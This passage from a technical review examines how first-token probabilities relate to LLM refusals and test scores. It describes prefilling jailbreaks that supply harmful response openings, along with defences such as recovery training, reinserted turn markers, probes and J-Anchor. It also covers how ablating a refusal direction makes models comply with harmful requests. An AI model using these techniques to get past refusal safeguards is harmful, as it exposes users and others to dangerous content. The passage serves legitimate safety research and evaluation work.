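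Models can also lose the learned behaviour easily. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma 2 on harmless instructions, and within 50 steps its refusal rate after 100 supplied tokens fell from 90% to 10%. They suggest that ordinary training rewards smooth continuation, which conflicts with breaking off mid-answer. Qi and colleagues report that harmless fine-tuning weakened their recovery-trained Llama 2 less than the original model. Both results can be true, because a model can lose much of what recovery training added and still be safer than the original.

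### Starting the turn again

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins. Its response starts after the marker for the assistant's turn. Zhang and colleagues paused the model partway through a harmful answer, inserted this marker again, and let the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contained a refusal, the system returned it and stopped. Otherwise it discarded them and continued the original answer.

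This restored most refusals without any training. After 500 supplied tokens, Gemma 2 refused between 79% and 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time on AdvBench. Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in their four models, and it was weakest in Qwen3-8B.

The Claude result is harder to interpret than the others. Zhang and colleagues could not insert the marker through Anthropic's programming interface (API), so they added another assistant message containing only the word "assistant" and assumed that a marker would come with it. But according to Anthropic's API reference, the API combines consecutive assistant messages into one turn. If it did so during the experiment, Claude's input had an extra word at the end of the answer and no new marker, though that word may have worked like a marker anyway. The results for open models don't have this problem because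 the experimenters controlled the whole text.

The marker effectively starts a new turn, and safety training has taught the model to refuse at the start of a turn if the preceding text is harmful. That text now includes part of a harmful answer. Whether the model refuses therefore depends on whether it is at the start of a turn, not just on how much it has written.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless responses, using hidden states from every 25th position over the first 500 tokens. Probes on the state at a reinserted marker were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples across several model families, and consistently outperformed probes on the state at the last token of the response.

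In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for harmful and harmless cases overlapped directly after the request. As the response grew longer, they separated at the marker but overlapped more at the last token. This comparison comes from plots that compress each hidden state to two dimensions, which may cause some of the overlap. The marker probes still caught nearly all harmful text up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length they were trained on.

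We can conclude that a model continuing a harmful answer still has the information it needs to recognise the harm. It is less clear whether the model uses that information while writing. In one example from Gemma 2, internal features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the reinserted marker. This suggests that the model might assess the text for refusal mainly at the start of a turn, but a single example is weak evidence.

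The near-perfect accuracy may partly reflect one model's writing style, because the harmful training texts all came from the fine-tuned GPT model and the harmless ones from public chat collections. The long supplied openings also came from that GPT model. However, style can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues used the released probes for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-8B on harmful text from a different model, and only 0% to 2.5% of the harmful responses got past them. The Llama 3.1 probe wasn't flagging everything, since it raised refusals on XSTest only from 7.6% to 8.4%.

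Reinserting the marker caused more false alarms. With a check every 25 tokens, Llama 3.1's refusals on XSTest rose from 7.6% to 40.8%, and Qwen3.5's from 6.0% to 48.0%. The second grader found smaller increases, from 6.8% to 11.6% and from 4.4% to 20.4%. So the marker seems to make refusal more likely in general, in addition to prompting a response to the harm.

A reading at a reinserted marker depends on the response so far, so unlike a reading at the original first position, it could in principle distinguish a harmful response from a safe one to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because their harmful and harmless responses came from different requests.

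### The refusal signal fades faster than the harm signal

Yang and colleagues tracked refusal and harm separately as the model read a supplied opening. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a hidden state from the middle of the network into the words it makes the model more likely to write. They scored refusal using words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and harm using words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". A score of 0 is the average for harmless conversations, and each unit is one standard deviation.

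Llama 3.1 was given the same short opening on 572 harmful requests. It produced a harmful response to 383 of them and not to the other 189.

| Signal and outcome | First supplied token | Last supplied token | Average while continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score, harmful response | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal score, no harmful response | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harm score, harmful response | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
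| Harm score, no harmful response | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

Since the opening was always the same, the third of attempts that failed must have done so mainly because of differences between the requests. At the first supplied token, the two groups had almost equal harm scores, but their refusal scores already differed, and that gap grew by the end of the opening. The refusal score was therefore a better guide to recovery than the harm score. The scores in the last column are less informative, because a model that is writing a refusal will have a high refusal score.

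The team then tested a defence, J-Anchor, which records both scores just before the supplied opening and uses them to set a target for the refusal signal. Whenever the signal falls too low, J-Anchor adds some of it back to the hidden state. After 500 supplied tokens, this reduced the share of harmful responses to at most 2.5% for the three main models and at most 11.5% for Qwen3-8B.

Adding similar corrections in random directions left the share of harmful responses on StrongREJECT at 80.5% for Llama 3.1, 59.1% for Qwen3.5 and 53.0% for Qwen3-8B, so the refusal direction matters in these models. But in Gemma 4, random directions worked almost as well as the refusal direction, with 0.3% harmful responses. Any large enough disturbance may stop Gemma 4 from continuing the harmful text.

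In another test on Qwen3.5, the team corrected the signal only while the model was reading the 500 supplied tokens, then let it continue without correction. With this defence, 7% to 18% of the responses were harmful, compared with 83% to 92% without it. The supplied text was the same in both conditions, so the opening has much of its effect through the internal state the model builds while reading it, and changing that state can undo most of the effect.

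### Why control is different from natural prediction

An opening can have a large effect when supplied and still matter little for prediction in normal use, because the model rarely writes it. Without an attack, Llama 2 gave harmful responses to about 1.5% of the HEx-PHI requests. If its own harmful openings led to harmful responses 42.1% of the time, as the five supplied tokens did, then at most 0.015 / 0.421, or about 3.6%, of its responses could have started that way. How well first tokens predict the outcome would then depend mostly on the other 96%, which prefilling doesn't test.

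Qi and colleagues also varied Llama 2's sampling settings to give it more chances to write a harmful opening itself. This attack succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests before recovery training and 11.3% after. The training may have taught the model to recover from harmful openings it sampled. But half of the recovery examples were ordinary refusals from the first token, so the training may instead have helped mainly by making the model open with a refusal more reliably.

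Other attacks change the request until the model complies. Zhang and colleagues tried four of these on AdvBench requests. Recovery training lowered the attacks' average success rate from 47.0% to 12.0% on Llama 2, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% on Gemma 2. Learning to stop after a harmful opening therefore did little to protect Gemma 2 against harmful answers that began in other ways.

### Who can still supply an opening

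Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its response, but when a model runs on a company's servers, the company decides whether users can do this. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation recommended supplying an opening to skip introductions or enforce a format, although this did not work with extended thinking mode. Anthropic removed the feature from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more*.

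Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers that both models, like Claude Fable 5, return an error if a request includes the start of the response. It recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead. The API reference still describes supplying the start of a response for models that support it. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the Claude Sonnet 4 experiment on these newer models through the public API, which makes it hard to tell whether the models have become better at recovering or Anthropic has only blocked this test.

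## Refusal scores and attributions taken from the first token

Studies of refusal often compare thousands of altered prompts or models, and generating and judging a full response for each would be slow. Researchers therefore often run the model once on each prompt, without generating any text, and combine the probabilities of candidate first tokens into a score that stands in for the chance of refusal. Unlike the experiments with supplied openings, this approach measures the openings the model would write itself.

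### The log-odds score

A widely copied version of the score comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model family, they list the tokens that usually begin its refusals. For Gemma and Llama 3 the list contains only "I", as in "I cannot". For Qwen it also contains "As", as in "As an AI". If P is the total first-position probability of the listed tokens, the score is

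score = log(P / (1 − P))

The score is 0 when P is 0.5 and positive when a refusal opening is more likely than any other kind.

In the *SDialog* measurements, Llama 3 8B's average probability of 0.95 for "I" on harmful requests corresponds to a score of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. On harmless requests no token averaged more than 0.26, so the score was at most log(0.26/0.74), or −1.05. The two kinds of request are therefore at least 4 units apart. (These are scores of average probabilities, which differ from average scores. Two prompts with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.91 also average 0.95, but their scores are 4.60 and 2.31, with an average of 3.45.)

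Log-odds are useful because they spread out probabilities close to 0 or 1. They also respond more evenly to changes inside the model. If something raises the logit of "I" by a small amount δ, the log-odds rise by δ whatever P is, but the probability rises by about P(1 − P)δ. That is 0.25δ when P is 0.5 and 0.0475δ when P is 0.95. A researcher who tracked the probability would therefore see only small effects on the prompts the model is most likely to refuse.

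### Attributing the score to words and components

Attribution means working out which parts of the prompt or the model are responsible for an output. The simplest method is to change one part and measure its effect as the resulting change in the score.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a way to measure how each word in the prompt affects the first-token distribution. It replaces one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, with either all zeros, the embedding of a padding token, or the average embedding of whitespace tokens. The model then computes a new first-token distribution, and the method compares its entropy with the original's. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidate tokens, so it is just as low when the model is sure to open with "I" as when it is sure to open with "Sure". The method therefore identifies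 the words that make the opening more or less certain, which may differ from the words that make refusal more or less likely.

Changing one part at a time can also miss important parts. If either of two words in a request is enough to trigger a refusal, the model still refuses when only one is removed, so the method assigns no effect to either word.

Recomputing the score for every part takes many runs. A faster method differentiates the score with respect to all the hidden states in a single backward pass, then multiplies each derivative by the size of the change being studied. This works well for small changes, but deleting a word or switching off a component may be too large a change for an accurate estimate.

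Researchers often switch off attention heads, which carry information between token positions. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The model nearly always answered these questions with a letter, even those it usually refused when the options were removed. When the team switched off the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect.

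The team describes this as refusal re-emerging. The log-odds of opening with "I" rose a lot, from about −4.9 to −2.9, but the model would still open with something else about 95% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that these heads suppress the refusal opening, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse without them. In Qwen3-8B, the probability of a refusal opening stayed near zero.

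Another problem is that a component may raise or lower the model's scores for many words, including the refusal words. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) checks for this by measuring how strongly components favour eight refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", over eight compliance words, such as "Sure" and "Here", then repeating the measurement with 16 control vocabularies of the same size. If the result for the original words is close to the median of the controls, the component has no special connection with refusal.

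### From the score to the whole response

An attribution of the first-token score explains why the model is likely to open in a certain way. Whether it also explains why the model refuses depends on what happens after the opening. The overall refusal rate is

refusal rate = Σ p(t) × V(t)

where p(t) is the probability of first token t and V(t) is the chance of refusal after it. Changing a word or a component can affect both, but the score depends only on p(t).

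The model from the first section opens with "I" 60% of the time and "Here" 40% of the time. It refuses in 95% of responses that open with "I" and 10% of those that open with "Here", so its overall refusal rate is 61%. If deleting a word from the prompt lowered the refusal rate after "I" to 50% without changing the opening probabilities, the overall rate would fall to 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 34%. The first-token refusal score would stay the same, so an attribution based on it would assign the word no effect.

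The direct way to check for such errors is to compute the same attribution twice, once with the score and once with refusal rates from full responses. Such comparisons seem to be rare, probably because they require much more computation. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one on one prompt takes 1,024 short runs with the score. Using refusal rates takes more than 100,000 full responses, because estimating each rate to within about five percentage points requires around 100 samples.

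Arditi and colleagues used the first-token score to choose a direction in a model's hidden states to add or remove. They computed candidate directions at many layers and prompt positions by subtracting the model's average hidden state on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. From the candidates that met two conditions, they chose the one whose removal lowered the average score on harmful instructions the most. Adding the direction had to make the average score on harmless instructions positive, and removing it could only slightly change the first-token probabilities on those instructions.

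They also excluded the last fifth of the layers. A direction found there might only stop the model from writing "I", which would give an excellent score without necessarily changing whether the model refuses.

The team then tested the directions chosen with the first-token score in 13 models and found that they also affected full responses of up to 512 tokens. Removing the direction made the models comply with many harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous".

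The direction's effect varied with the prompt format. The team also edited the models' weights to remove the direction permanently. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 79.9% of 159 harmful requests without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses a related score, the log-probability of the phrase "I can't", to estimate how training examples change refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. The phrase covers about 88% of the model's refusals, but the score predicts an AI judge's refusal labels for full responses with an AUROC of only 0.764.

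Part of the reason may be that a phrase score ignores equivalent phrases. If a model is certain to refuse but equally likely to write "I can't" and "I cannot", it gets a lower score than a model that always writes "I can't". The measurement may also be faulty. Habibi and colleagues report very low log-probabilities even for prompts that the model refuses, with cut-offs between refusal and compliance near −28. That is a probability below one in a trillion, which is hard to reconcile with a phrase that covers most refusals. An error in converting the prompt or the phrase into tokens could produce such values, so the AUROC may understate how well a correctly measured score separates refusal from compliance.

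### Probes and trained refusal tokens

A probe on the hidden state needs labelled examples but no list of refusal words. *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* (2025), an ICLR workshop paper, fits a logistic regression to the hidden state at the first token of the response. The regression predicts refusal with 93.1% accuracy on held-out examples, though how good that is depends on how often the model refused. Changing the hidden state also flipped the model's decisions, so the state influences the outcome as well as predicting it.

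Another approach is to train the model to begin each response with a token that marks it as a refusal or an ordinary answer. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, added two such tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B and put the matching one before every response in the training data. The probability of the refusal token at the first position then serves as a score for all refusals, however they are worded. If the probability is above a threshold the operator chooses, the program writes the refusal token and the model continues from there.

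Moving the threshold changes the refusal rate without retraining. With a lower threshold, the model refuses more of the requests it should refuse, but also more of those it should answer. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions the model should refuse and 379 it should answer, and Llama 3.1 70B judged the full responses. They also trained versions with five refusal tokens for different kinds of refusal, such as refusals for safety reasons or because a question is incomplete, so that an operator can adjust each kind separately.

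Jain and colleagues count correcting a false premise as a refusal. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model writes the refusal token and explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it writes the answer token and gives a false date. The researchers note that a refusal may not follow the refusal token, so they judged the responses rather than relying on the token.

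### Refusal-Gated Decoding

Some systems use an early signal to decide how to generate the response. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem caused by temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which gives more varied text but also more chances to miss a refusal. With only two candidate tokens, the log-odds are divided by the temperature, so a probability of 0.95 for "I" falls to about 0.81 at a temperature of 2.

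Howard and colleagues tested seven small and medium-sized models on 2,650 prompts. When a model refused a prompt under greedy decoding, it still refused in an average of 91.9% of samples at temperature 2. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries.

Their method starts with greedy decoding and checks after each token whether the text could still be one of the model's known refusal openings. "I" passes, for instance, because it could become "I cannot". At the first mismatch, the system discards the text and samples a new response at the high temperature. If there is no mismatch, it returns the greedy response. The method raised the average share of preserved refusals to 98.3%. Since most compliant responses fail the check within a few tokens, it typically delayed them by only 2% to 4%.

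Before the model writes anything, a second version uses a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token to estimate the chance that the greedy response will be a refusal. For Qwen2.5 7B, the system goes straight to high-temperature sampling if the estimate is at most 0.21, returns the greedy response if it is at least 0.97, and uses the text check in between. The estimates had AUROCs of 0.992 to 0.996 across the seven models.

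These values are so high partly because the task is easy. Greedy decoding gives essentially one response per prompt, so the prompt alone could in principle be enough to predict it perfectly. Also, half of the prompts were openly harmful and half were harmless, so telling them apart would be enough to predict most refusals.

However, the score seems to capture more than harmfulness. Howard and colleagues compared their refusal-based system with a probe that detects harmful prompts from the same end-of-prompt state. On JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics, the probe flagged 61% to 77% of the prompts that the models did not refuse. Their system wrongly classified at most 2% of those prompts as refused, partly because of its text check.

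### Refusals that open with other words

The seven models produced 8,512 greedy refusals, and the text check missed 715 of them, or 8.4%. The miss rate ranged from 2.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 20.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. About 37% of the missed refusals opened by deflecting the request, and 26% by objecting to it, for example by calling it illegal. Another 25% refused outright in words that were not on the check's list, such as "No, I cannot". Only 4% opened as if the model would comply and then declined, usually within a few dozen tokens.

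Some of the 715 may not be refusals. Three AI judges labelled the responses by majority vote, and their verdict matched the human annotators' verdict in 45 of 50 test cases. In the other five, the AI judges labelled the response a refusal, but most of the human annotators did not.

A list of refusal openings can be especially misleading when the model words its refusals differently across the conditions being compared. Howard and colleagues looked at harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 7B had refused under greedy decoding. When they raised the temperature from 1 to 2, the share of samples with a known refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but the share of coherent responses that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the drop came from refusals with less familiar wording, so measuring only openings would greatly overstate how much less safe the model had become.

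The reason for refusing also affects the wording. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a different direction in the hidden states for each. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals due to missing abilities or unclear requests. A token list based on harmful requests may therefore work poorly for other refusals. Kainan and Zychlinski criticise the Arditi score for needing a handmade token list, which their own classifier does not use.

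The lists are also in English. As *Minionese* (2026) notes, researchers first demonstrated the refusal direction in English too. A Spanish refusal that begins "Lo siento" would score very low on a list that contains only "I". Adding words doesn't always help, since "Je" can begin both a refusal and a helpful answer in French. The size of the error probably varies a lot between languages.

### When "I" begins an answer

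The opposite error occurs when a helpful answer begins with a listed token, as in "I'd be happy to help". Epifantsev and colleagues checked for this error in responses to their hazardous-knowledge questions without answer options. In Llama 3.1 8B, 99.5% of refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of other responses.

Despite these nearly perfect figures, about 13% of the responses that opened with "I" were not refusals, because refusals were much rarer than other responses. About 3,694 of the 3,713 refusals opened with "I", as did about 560 of the 32,967 other responses. For Qwen3-8B, with "I" and "As" on the list, 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other responses had a listed opening. This model refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 responses, so about 40% of the responses with a listed opening were not refusals.

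The true error rates could be higher or lower because Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", most of which begin with "I". Refusals worded differently would count as ordinary responses, whether or not they opened with "I".

### Affirmative openings as a measure of harm

Researchers also use the reverse of a refusal score, the probability that a response begins affirmatively, as a measure of whether an attack has made a model harmful. A response can begin with "Sure, here is" and then offer only generalities, drift to another subject or decline after all. The chance of a harmful response is

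P(harmful) = P(A) × P(harmful | A) + P(not A) × P(harmful | not A)

where A is an affirmative opening. The opening measures only P(A). Suppose that one attack produces an affirmative opening 90% of the time and a second does so 50% of the time, but harmful content follows in 30% of those cases for the first and 80% for the second. If other openings never lead to harm, the first attack succeeds 27% of the time and the second 40%. Ranking them by their openings would put them in the wrong order.

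In the diffusion-model experiments described earlier, the same affirmative opening led to harmful responses much more often in LLaDA than in Dream. A measure based on the opening would have scored both models at 100%.

The second term in the formula also matters, because harmful answers don't have to begin with an affirmative word like "Sure". When Llama 3.1 8B answered the hazardous-knowledge questions, its most common first tokens were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). A low probability of "Sure" is therefore weak evidence that a model will withhold harmful information.

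Arditi and colleagues warn that even searching a whole response for refusal phrases doesn't show whether the text is coherent or harmful. They therefore report a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Coherence needs its own check, since a broken model may neither refuse nor help. In a pilot by Howard and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B with its default sampling settings produced degenerate text in 99.97% of responses at a temperature of 2. The team had to change the sampling method before it could measure refusal.

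## Answer letters and opening words in multiple-choice and mathematics tests

Like refusal scores, knowledge tests often use the probabilities at the first position instead of a generated answer. MMLU, a widely used test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, is a typical example. The prompt lists the options as A to D, and the letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. Researchers call this first-token evaluation.

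First-token evaluation made sense for the language models of around 2020. Wang, Hu and colleagues write in *Look at the Text* (2024) that models such as BERT had an output layer that could only choose among the given options, and that the original GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that its written answers were hard to interpret. The method also takes little compute and avoids the need to work out which option a written answer means. Searching the text for patterns is unreliable because each model words its answers differently, and using a strong model as the grader costs more and is harder to reproduce.

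Chat models don't always start their answer with a letter. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "I" 0.08, and the letters A to D 0.006, 0.003, 0.009 and 0.002. First-token evaluation compares only the letters, so it records C. If the program also rescales the four letters to add up to 1, C gets 45%, and readers can't tell from the result that the model would start with a letter only 2% of the time.

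### When the letter and the written answer disagree

In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang, Ma and much the same team had already measured how often this goes wrong. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, all now old, on MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from American opinion surveys. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. To identify the option chosen in each written survey answer, they trained a classifier on responses they had labelled by hand. It was 99% accurate, compared with 55% for simple text matching.

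On the survey, the letter and the written answer differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7B Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the 70B model. The table shows the MMLU results and includes a row for Gemma 7B from *Look at the Text*.

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
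| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

First-token evaluation underestimated every model's accuracy, but the accuracy gap is much smaller than the rate at which the letter and the text disagree. In many disagreements both answers are presumably wrong, and some of the others cancel out because the letter is right on one question and the text on another. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the letter predicts the response.

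Conversational preambles such as "Sure" are one cause of the disagreement, and refusals are another. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the survey questions and every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. A model that starts its response with "I cannot" still assigns a small probability to each answer letter, so first-token evaluation can record an opinion that the model would have declined to express. On the survey, Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by including "Refused" among the scored options, but a model can refuse without choosing that option.

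The third cause is copying. One of the four instructions included a made-up example that ended "Answer: C". With this instruction, the first-token method gave C for about 85% of the survey questions with Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% when the instruction just asked the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread much more evenly. When the example ended "Answer: A/B/C" instead, both the first-token answers and the written answers shifted towards A and B.

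In the follow-up study, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's letter or text answers change less when irrelevant details of the question change. They introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options on MMLU, then measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the model always gives the same one. When they reordered the options, Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.04 for the letter and 0.68 for the text, and Gemma 7B's was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B v0.2, whose letter and text usually agreed, both were 0.52.

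Some of the instability may come from reading the wrong position. Gemma usually started by repeating "Answer:", which put the letter at the third token, and Llama 2 started with a space. Reading Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second made the letters slightly more robust, but still less robust than the answers in the text.

### Supplying a neutral lead-in

If a model would write other words before its answer letter, an experimenter can supply those words. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They started each response with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " and then measured the letter probabilities. Attackers use the same technique to supply harmful openings.

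Reading a model's answer from its first token can fail in two ways. In misalignment, the most likely first token is not an option letter. In misinterpretation, it is a letter but doesn't express a choice, as in "A possible answer could be C". A lead-in such as "my answer is:" should reduce both, because "A" is rarely an article after those words.

The team tested eight models on 14 benchmarks. The lead-in raised the share of MMLU questions on which Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first token was a valid letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. It worked less well for Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, where the share rose from 10.7% to 41.2%.

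Llama 3.1's accuracy rose by less than these figures might suggest. When the program compared only the letters, the model scored 63.1% on MMLU without the lead-in and 68.4% with it. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's ranking of the letters was very informative about the right answer even when it was almost certain to write something else first. The ranking was much less informative for Gemma 2 9B, which scored 33.9% without the lead-in and 72.1% with it.

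The lead-in raised each model's average accuracy across the benchmarks by 1.8 to 25.9 points. A few individual scores fell, however. Gemma 7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions, for example, dropped from 77.5% to 64.3%. Asking the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options was less reliable. On MMLU, this raised Phi-4's accuracy from 76.4% to 78.8% but lowered Ministral 8B's from 62.1% to 57.0%. The lead-in also made the letter probabilities match more closely how often the model was right.

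However, a lead-in changes the response as well as the position at which the program reads it. A model whose response already begins with "my answer is:" cannot reason before answering, and it will rarely decline to answer. That may be acceptable on a knowledge test, but on an opinion survey the resulting letter could misrepresent a model that would normally refuse.

Lead-ins have also worked less well for simulating survey respondents. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave ten open-weight models descriptions of real people and had the models predict those people's answers. They compared eight ways of getting an answer across 32 million simulated responses. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here counts every answer option equally. On three surveys about voting, starting the response with "My answer is" raised the score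 by only 0.01 to 0.07 over plain first-token evaluation. The best method on those surveys raised it by 0.15 to 0.24. That method forced the model to write a short structured record whose answer field could contain only a valid option.

The name of that field is a kind of lead-in, so the exact form of a lead-in may matter a lot. The comparison can't show why, because the methods also differ in their instructions and in how they choose the answer. On a fourth survey, about social and cultural change, neither method made much difference.

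### How evaluation programs score answers now

First-token evaluation is still common, but there are other options. The widely used open-source testing program lm-evaluation-harness can either calculate the probability of each answer choice or generate text and extract the answer, according to its *Concepts & Architecture* page. Its *Task Configuration Reference* describes a setting that inserts a lead-in at the start of the model's response.

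Multiple-choice tests can also be scored by comparing probabilities without using letters. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes both lettered scoring and cloze scoring, which appends the full text of each option to the question separately and compares the options' probabilities. The prompt doesn't include the other options, so their order can't affect the result. But the probability of a full answer may still differ from how often the model would give that answer when generating a response freely.

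The choice of scoring method often depends on what a company lets outsiders see. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could not get option probabilities for Claude 3.5 or for reasoning models such as o3-mini. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, scored open-weight models by the probability of each option and closed models by the text they generated. This may be unavoidable, but the scoring method could account for part of any difference between the open-weight and closed models' scores.

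Reading an answer letter at the first position is even harder to justify for reasoning models, since they normally write a thinking trace before answering. Their final answers can also be hard to find because the models often depart from the requested format, so *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses a second language model to extract them.

### Does the problem persist in newer models?

First-token probabilities can give a very different test score from written answers, at least in open-weight models released in 2025. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers and 21.1%, slightly worse than guessing, when the test program chose answers by comparing letter probabilities at the start of the model's turn.

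The combination of prompt and position caused the fault. When Verma removed the chat formatting and gave the model five worked examples, comparing probabilities gave 75.8%. Without chat markers, the model continues a text in which the letter comes next, rather than starting a new turn in which it may write something else first.

The gap between written answers and first-position letters was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B. The newest model had the largest gap, so we can't assume the problem shrinks as models improve, but three models from different families are too few to show a trend.

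A more complicated failure occurs when a prompt contains two questions. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and a short note about the passage it was based on. The models had to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly if they saw only the note, and could choose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D.

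In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1 at the first position, while the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. When allowed to write freely, the model wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line, answering the quoted question first and the forecasting question second. A program that compared only the five numbers at the first position would still have returned a forecast, even though the model was about to write "A" there.

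Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts read this way had an average AUROC of 0.493 for whether a reader would answer correctly, which is no better than chance. Starting the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about " raised it to 0.615, which is still weak. The new forecasts had slightly higher squared error than always predicting 50%. In all nine models tested on this prompt, the permitted numbers typically had less than half of the probability before the lead-in was added and more than half after.

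Low probability on the permitted answers is a warning sign, but rescaling can sometimes make the score useful. Guo and colleagues also examined a method in lm-polygraph, a toolkit for estimating a model's confidence, that asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of "True" at the first position. On factual questions from TriviaQA, this score had an average AUROC of 0.473 for predicting whether the three Qwen3 models had answered correctly. Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.860, although the two words together typically had a probability below one in ten million. The forecasts of reader success had already used the same kind of rescaling and were still no better than guessing. Only a comparison with the actual outcomes showed which rescaled scores were useful.

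Two smaller faults can also ruin a score. The chat formats of Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B left out a space before the response, so the models often gave their highest probability to a space token. In Phi-3, all five numbers started with the same token, so the first token could not distinguish them. Guo and colleagues recommend catching such problems by checking which token is most likely in the whole vocabulary and by letting the model write a few tokens freely.

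These tests need access to token probabilities, so they say little about the leading commercial models of 2026.

### Confident openings in mathematics

The first token can be the answer itself in a multiple-choice test, but in a mathematics problem it is usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To", and the answer comes much later. As described in the first section, forcing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to start with its twentieth-ranked first token lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems by only about two points. Kim and No repeated the experiment with larger and newer models. They treated the first meaningful token as the first token, skipping spaces and markers that open a thinking trace.

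| Model | Probability of preferred opener | Accuracy with preferred opener | Accuracy with twentieth-ranked opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 0.995 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 is the clearest case. It almost always starts with its preferred word, and its twentieth-ranked word has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Yet forcing it to start with that rare word barely changes its accuracy. About 3.3% of answers were wrong with the preferred word and 3.4% with the rare one. The opening word could still have changed the result on individual problems, but on at most 6.7% of them, even if no problem was answered wrongly with both words.

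A model can therefore be very confident about a first token that has almost no effect on whether the answer is right. The token's importance depends on how much prefix values differ between the possible first tokens, which the first-token distribution does not directly measure.

Qwen3.6 is a partial exception. Its error rate rose almost threefold, from 3.6% to 9.9%, although the 6.3-point fall in accuracy looks small next to a 260,000-fold difference in probability.

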